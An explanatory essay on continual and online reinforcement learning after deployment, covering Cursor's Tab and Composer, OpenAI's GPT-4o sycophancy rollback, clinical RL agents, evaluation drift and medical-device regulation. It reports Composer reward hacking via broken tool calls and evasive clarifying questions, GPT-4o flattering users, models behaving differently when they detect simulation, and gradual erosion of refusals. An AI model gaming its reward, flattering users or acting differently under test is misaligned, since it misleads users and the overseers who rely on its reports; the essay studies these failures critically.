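Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns those key presses into rewards. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

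$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The basic training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor took only 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect its results. Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

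That is convenient, but a high acceptance rate doesn't make the code safe. Suppose Tab can suggest a short piece of code with a security hole or a longer one without it. Programmers accept the short one 40% of the time and the long one 30% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.05, and training favours the code with the hole. The programmer may not discover the hole for months, and the customers whose data leak have no influence on the reward. Helping a user harm others can even earn a high reward, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud will be pleased to get it.

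### A new version every five hours

Cursor's Composer model does longer jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing a whole program. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how the company trained it on real use:

1. People work with the current version and produce billions of tokens, or small pieces of text.
2. Software converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters.
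3. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, the company releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This is very fast batch updating, close to online learning.

The company ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company reported these results itself and gave no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the changes are relative and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied messages, that share would fall to about 9.7%. The measures also resemble the reactions that Composer was trained on, so they are weak evidence that the code had fewer hidden faults.

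Later Composer models may not have learned this way. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user suspected that updates every five hours had suddenly made Composer 2 worse. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the company did not retrain Composer 2 every five hours and that the model stayed the same from day to day. They blamed a software bug, empty responses, a usage limit and a very long conversation. The user could not have told whether the model had changed.

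### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues found two cases in Composer.

One involved the commands that Composer sends to other software, known as tool calls. The training software originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so a broken call on a hard task avoided the penalty for failing. Suppose an attempt with valid calls succeeds 20% of the time, and success scores 1 and failure −1. The average score is −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, broken calls can become more likely even though they earn no reward. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this explanation doesn't require intention. They fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures, so a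 broken call would score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an attempt with valid calls.

In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and a question contains no code to penalise. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they did not publish the new formula. Penalising every question would also be risky, because the model might make a dangerous edit to avoid the penalty.

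Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real use than in simulation, but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. Their two examples fit this argument, because both faults left users without the work they had asked for. The argument is less reassuring about faults that users enjoy, because users may not complain about them.

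### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable, or sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This was a batch update, and user feedback entered earlier, during training, when OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account is more cautious, saying that changes involving feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but together may have weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback probably contributed, but neither account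 measures how much.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' clicks is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If clicks make up 35% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.695 to 0.640. Two changes then each raise the share of clicks by five percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, at 0.680 to 0.660, so testing them separately would find nothing wrong. Together they raise the share to 45%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.680 to 0.665.

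OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on clicks, preferences and usage, so it was badly suited to catching a model that pleased people too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

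The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the old model but couldn't reverse what people had already done on the new one's advice. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 had acted on a harmful reply, that would be 5,000 people. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good.

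### A better average and worse emergencies

A model can also improve on average while getting worse in the few cases where mistakes matter most. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this with a language model that asks about a patient's condition and then chooses what to do. They trained it on computer-generated cases rather than real patients, and its reward did not come from users' reactions.

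The reward was a score for the final decision, minus 0.03 for each question. A decision that scored 0.90 after three questions therefore received a reward of 0.81. The table shows the results for two of the three tasks. In the prescription task, the model had already learned from examples of careful questioning.

| | Average score, all cases | Average score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
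|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Repeat prescriptions, before | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Repeat prescriptions, after | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

In the diagnosis task, asking fewer questions added about 0.02 to the average score, more than half of the overall gain. Worse results in high-risk cases lowered the average by only 0.002, because two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. In one of those emergencies, the best possible policy asked for four findings, then started emergency treatment, and scored 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question, then admitted the patient, and scored 0.17.

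Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, even though Murphy and Saenz repeated the training three times. The prescription result comes from seven high-risk cases and one training run. In the third task, choosing a dose of a blood thinner, the same training raised the score for patients at high risk of clots from 0.396 to 0.627. The trained system achieved this by treating aggressively after asking very little, which could harm patients at risk of bleeding.

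Murphy and Saenz then added a reward during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient. In the diagnosis task, this brought the high-risk score back to 0.157 and raised the overall score to 0.313. It did not help much with prescriptions, where the high-risk score ended at 0.043. In the blood-thinner task, when the reward was too large, the model asked 4.1 questions per case, compared with about three under the best policy, and the overall score fell. Composer asked too many questions when there was no penalty for asking, while the clinical model asked too few when each question was penalized. In both cases the designers had to find the right penalty by watching what the model did.

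### Testing a model that keeps changing

If a company releases a new version every five hours, it will release about 67 more versions while a safety institute runs two weeks of tests on one. The company can run short automated tests on every version, but frequent releases increase the danger of bio-creep, the accumulation of declines too small to detect individually. If the share of dangerous requests refused fell by an undetectable 0.01 percentage points with each release, it would fall by 17.5 points over a year of about 1,750 releases.

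The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could happen without an attack. In its hypothetical case, a coding assistant at first refuses to write malware. Users sometimes push back, many of them for good reasons, such as testing their own security. If training rewards user satisfaction, the model learns that giving in is usually rewarded, and it gradually refuses less. New learning could also overwrite safety training through the forgetting described earlier.

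The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version, re-testing it when it exceeds that limit, and logging what it learns. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed these measures. Testing more often also creates a problem if the test conversations become training data, because the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

Learning during use can also make a model follow its rules more often. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), one language model tried to make another break the rules in its system prompt, adapting its attacks as the defender improved. The defender followed the rules 27% of the time without updates, and 75% of the time with the best of three methods for updating its parameters. Giving it examples from earlier conversations without changing its parameters did not help; it followed the rules 24% of the time.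 The experiment used a small model and 100 simulated scenarios. A program checked whether each reply followed the rules, so an attacker's displeasure didn't count against the defender. Rewarding user satisfaction might have made the defender follow the rules less often.

### Could learning change a model's goals?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that learning after release could change a model's goals and suggests three ways this could happen. The developer no longer selects the training data, so the model may learn whatever its job rewards, much as people in sales can become more manipulative. A model may also reason about a conflict between its goals, such as being helpful and being honest, and store a conclusion that affects all its later work. Copies that share a memory could then pass such changes to one another.

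These are predictions based on limited observations. The essay cites chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text from which other people could recreate them. But people did the copying, and the models had no shared memory. It also cites researchers who trained a system to help a simulated student with homework while hiding signs of AI use. That shows how a task can reward deception, but not that a released model's goals have changed. Composer's faults don't show this either, because its reward explains them well enough. The essay argues that the risks are much greater when updates are unlimited and unreadable than when a model stores what it learns as text. Continual learning could also help, according to the essay, because developers could retrain a model soon after noticing a new fault.

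People who build these products mainly reply that real use exposes faults that simulations miss. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and then behaves differently. Simulated training can also encourage cheating. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor and found it more prone to reward hacking.

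This is a strong argument for watching real use closely, but a company can do that without training the model on what users like. OpenAI discovered how sycophantic GPT-4o had become by monitoring it while it was not learning from its users.

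## Should a policy be frozen or keep learning after release?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that monitoring a system without letting it learn often wastes information. They see little reason for a policy to wait for retraining if the company already records how well each decision turned out. People who prefer frozen policies reply that patients and customers should get the system that was tested. A third group would allow updates only if each one passes a test before release.

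### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to what they call measurable deployment. The system must still receive a reward it can trust, and the world must be too complicated for training to produce a policy that is best in every situation. A program that has completely solved draughts has nothing left to learn. Elsewhere, they say, a fixed policy goes stale for four reasons:

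- Its own decisions change the situation, as when a recommendation system changes people's tastes.
- Conditions change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or worn parts.
- The goals change, for example because of a new law.
- New situations arise that training never covered, including rare disasters that the policy treats as impossible.

All four could affect an insulin calculator. A patient who trusts it may eat more freely, and may later take up running, become pregnant and need a lower glucose target, and start a drug that nobody in the training data took.

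The usual remedy is to retrain when performance falls below a level that people have set. Performance then rises and falls again until the next retraining. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of adaptation, but object that people choose when and how it happens, so the system improves only as fast as people notice problems. They also cite earlier work showing that when a system can't observe everything, continual adjustment can beat settling on one policy, even if the world's rules stay the same. For example, a stressful fortnight may raise a patient's glucose. The calculator has no record of stress, but it can follow the effect by continuing to adjust.

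They answer the safety objection in a similar way. A fixed policy may pass exhaustive tests, but as conditions change it either becomes less safe or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. They point to research on safe learning, including the shields described earlier, and add that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without being rebuilt. They also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback.

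Freezing a policy doesn't keep it safe. This is a reason to monitor and update it, which people can do without letting it update itself. Most safe-learning research has been tested in simulation, so it is weak evidence about safety for patients. When a safety rule changes, the developer should add the new rule to the software and check that it works, because changing the reward signal isn't enough.

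### What Lyft tested

Their main example of a large system that learns in use is the matching software at Lyft, a North American ride-hailing company. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software pairs waiting riders with free drivers every few seconds. The older method largely ignored where a trip would leave the driver. The new one estimates how much an average driver at each place and time will earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and go on to earn \$300 and \$150, the estimate is the average, \$225.

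The software updates these estimates after each match:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of being at the starting place and time, $V(s')$ is the value at the destination, $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the trip's length, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the starting value is \$225, the fare is \$45 and the destination is worth \$200. If we ignore the discount, the trip was worth \$245, or \$20 more than expected. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the starting value rises to \$227.

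Only the values change in this way, and a fixed optimisation method does the pairing. Azagirre and colleagues also chose not to use a neural network for the values, because they considered it too opaque to run in real time in such an important part of the business.

For a month in 2021, Lyft tested the new method by repeatedly switching it on and off for whole regions, a design called a switchback experiment. Lyft couldn't test it on half of the riders because both halves would have shared the same drivers, so better positioning of drivers would have helped everyone and hidden the difference. If a region used the new method at a certain hour one week, it used the old method at that hour the next. The effects took two or three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours, and the team discarded data from around each switch.

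With the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than \$30 million a year and introduced the method everywhere later in 2021.

Behdin and colleagues credit these gains to learning in real time, but the new method also looked further ahead than the old one, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A version that looked ahead using values learned from old records and kept fixed for a week might have achieved much of the same improvement. Earlier ride-hailing systems worked like that, but Azagirre and colleagues report no comparison with one. They do show that the values in Miami rose around New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, so the software was adapting, but the number of extra rides this produced is unknown.

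Behdin and colleagues also say that the switchback tests validated safety, but the published results cover service and revenue, not outcomes such as accidents. A bad match usually wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, and Azagirre and colleagues say that online learning is still mostly limited to games, simulations and fairly low-risk uses.

### The case for a locked version

If a policy is frozen, its trial results describe the policy that patients go on to use. An engineer investigating an overdose can enter the same readings and get the same dose. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, doesn't allow devices to learn while in use and requires identical inputs to give identical results.

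A fault in a locked version affects everyone who has that version, so the company knows whom to warn. If a dose calculator has learned separately for each of 10,000 patients, engineers have 10,000 policies to check, and the one that caused an overdose may have changed since. Good logs make the search possible, but it still takes longer than checking a single locked version.

Responsibility is also clearer when one company has released one version. If a learning system causes harm, the manufacturer can blame the hospital's data and the hospital can blame the manufacturer's learning procedure. Fixing the learning procedure in advance, as the Oralytics team did, makes the manufacturer responsible for it, though an injured patient might still struggle to show whether the manufacturer or the hospital was at fault.

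Locking also has drawbacks. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* says that regulators in China and Japan tend to approve locked versions, which makes the product predictable but gives up some of the benefit of machine learning. If the manufacturer finds an improvement, a lengthy new application can delay it while patients keep using the worse version.

A locked policy can also get worse without anyone noticing. Its faults are easier to trace, but only once someone suspects one. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing adaptive medical AI, points out that the US database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event. If patients' average time with low glucose rises from 20 to 30 minutes a day over two years, nobody has a specific incident to report.

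### Tested updates, and what they cost

The compromise is to update the policy in batches and test each update before release. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a report on monitoring heart safety in clinical trials, suggests letting a device learn in a low-risk setting and then freezing it until the next planned version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a retrained version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers tested the new version on patients whose data they had kept out of training. It had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and be no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Requiring both helps prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier.

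The drawback is delay, which matters more when conditions change faster. Suppose a patient needs 7 units of insulin at breakfast, and the requirement falls by 0.01 units a day as she gets fitter. Each breakfast gives an estimate of the right dose, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A learning calculator moves its dose a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new estimate. Its dose eventually lags behind the true requirement by an average of $0.01/\alpha$ units, and errors in the estimates make it vary around that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ units.

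| | Error from falling behind | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen for 180 days | Grows from 0 to 1.8 units | None |
| Learns slowly ($\alpha$ = 0.01) | 1 unit | 0.07 units |
| Learns faster ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 0.1 units | 0.23 units |
| Learns very fast ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 0.02 units | 0.58 units |

With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the learning calculator does much better than the frozen one. But if the patient's requirement stayed at 7 units, a frozen dose of 7 would be exactly right, while the dose from every learning calculator would keep fluctuating around 7. Continual learning therefore introduces some error even when the data aren't misleading, and it's worthwhile only if conditions change fast enough.

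### Prompts, insulin and sepsis

How soon harm becomes visible and whether it can be undone matter as much as the speed of change. If a sepsis policy is judged by deaths within 90 days and updates every week, it will have changed about a dozen times before the first patient's outcome is known. Restoring the old policy also won't reverse kidney damage that a patient has already suffered.

The last question is whether the feedback measures what matters. Behdin and colleagues accept that rewards can be late, rare or missing, and that a worn sensor can corrupt them. But they also list clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback that companies should use. Companies can count these reliably, but a model can earn more approval from users while treating them worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

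| | Health prompts | Insulin doses | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the best policy change? | Over weeks, as people tire of prompts | Over days or months for each patient | Probably over years, as medical practice changes |
| How soon does harm show? | Within days or weeks | Within hours for low glucose, years for damage from high glucose | Within hours for blood pressure, up to 90 days for deaths |
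| Can people undo it? | Usually | Usually, if someone treats a low in time | Often not |
| Does the feedback measure what matters? | Brushing time does fairly well, app use less so | Glucose does for daily control | Poorly, because sicker patients get different treatment |

Health prompts are the best candidates for learning during use because people's reactions change quickly and a bad prompt does little harm. The trials described earlier partly support this, since the software ran safely for months, but they didn't show that learning improved anyone's health.

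An insulin dose calculator should probably be partly frozen and partly able to learn. One patient's needs can change too quickly for a yearly update, and a glucose sensor shows the result of a dose within hours. The calculator could therefore adjust to each patient within narrow limits around a standard dose, while the developer would test any change to the shared model and release it on a schedule. Episodes of severe low blood sugar are too rare for one patient's data to reveal the risk in time, so the limits would have to be based on data from a much larger group.

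The case for locking the policy is much stronger for sepsis. A patient's condition changes by the hour, but a locked policy can still respond to new readings. The drugs' effects don't change every week, and a patient is usually treated for one episode, so most of what the software learns would come too late to help that person. The records are also misleading because they leave out some of the reasons for doctors' choices. Each new version would need a prospective trial before it replaced the old one.

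### What US rules allow

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The predetermined change control plan, mentioned at the start, lets it get permission for certain changes in advance. The plan is optional and has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It says whether people or software will make the change, whether every device will change in the same way or adapt to a particular clinic or patient, and how often updates will happen.
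- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the standard that each update must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

In FDA's webinar about the plans, *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff said that the impact assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. As explained earlier, this comparison limits bio-creep but doesn't prevent a later version from losing earlier improvements.

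The webinar also gave a hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't fall below a set level. The manufacturer doesn't need to ask FDA again before releasing a version that is 20% faster and meets that standard. The manufacturer can't use the plan to change the dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention the dose.

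The rules allow automatic updates. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, FDA says it will consider plans for them, but that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency early. For an insulin calculator, a limit might keep each learned dose within 10% of the dose from the standard formula. According to the National Law Review, FDA asks for the same three parts in the August 2025 edition. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that this edition also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

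Few manufacturers seem to use this freedom. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, and *AEGIS* describes devices on the market as "generally locked". *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that found most manufacturers don't use change control plans.

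Whether any authorised device learns continuously depends on what counts as learning. The iLet insulin system, described earlier, learns in the sense that it adapts to each user. The FDA is willing to consider plans to automatically retrain a model shared by many patients, but it's unclear whether it has authorised any device that does this.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act also lets manufacturers plan changes in advance. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the manufacturer set out at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation.

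*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. The term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device regulation, so a manufacturer might have to judge the same update by two standards.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. It is meant to prevent loops like the one in the cancer model described earlier, which withheld radiotherapy and then learned from the resulting deaths.

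An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

China's rule against learning during use still allows manufacturers to retrain a model between versions. If only the training data have changed, the NMPA treats the update as major when performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise the manufacturer can make the update without a new submission. Unless the regulator also requires a large enough test, a harmful update could count as minor. For example, if retraining lowered sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a comparison using 100 sick patients for each version would fail to find a significant difference about four times out of five.

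### Permission and evidence

A legal route for updates determines who may release one and under what conditions, but an update's safety depends on the test in the plan. Suppose a plan allows any new insulin model that predicts glucose as accurately as the original. A version could pass because it predicts slightly better on ordinary days, yet recommend dangerous doses on the few days when patients are ill. The manufacturer would then be allowed to release it without good evidence that it was safe.

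A limit on changes can also block a correction that a patient needs. If the plan limits changes to 10% of the standard dose, and a patient who has taken up running needs 30% less insulin, the calculator can't make the full correction even when her glucose readings clearly support it. Someone has to change her settings by hand, or the manufacturer has to ask for a wider limit and show that it is safe for everyone else who would get it.
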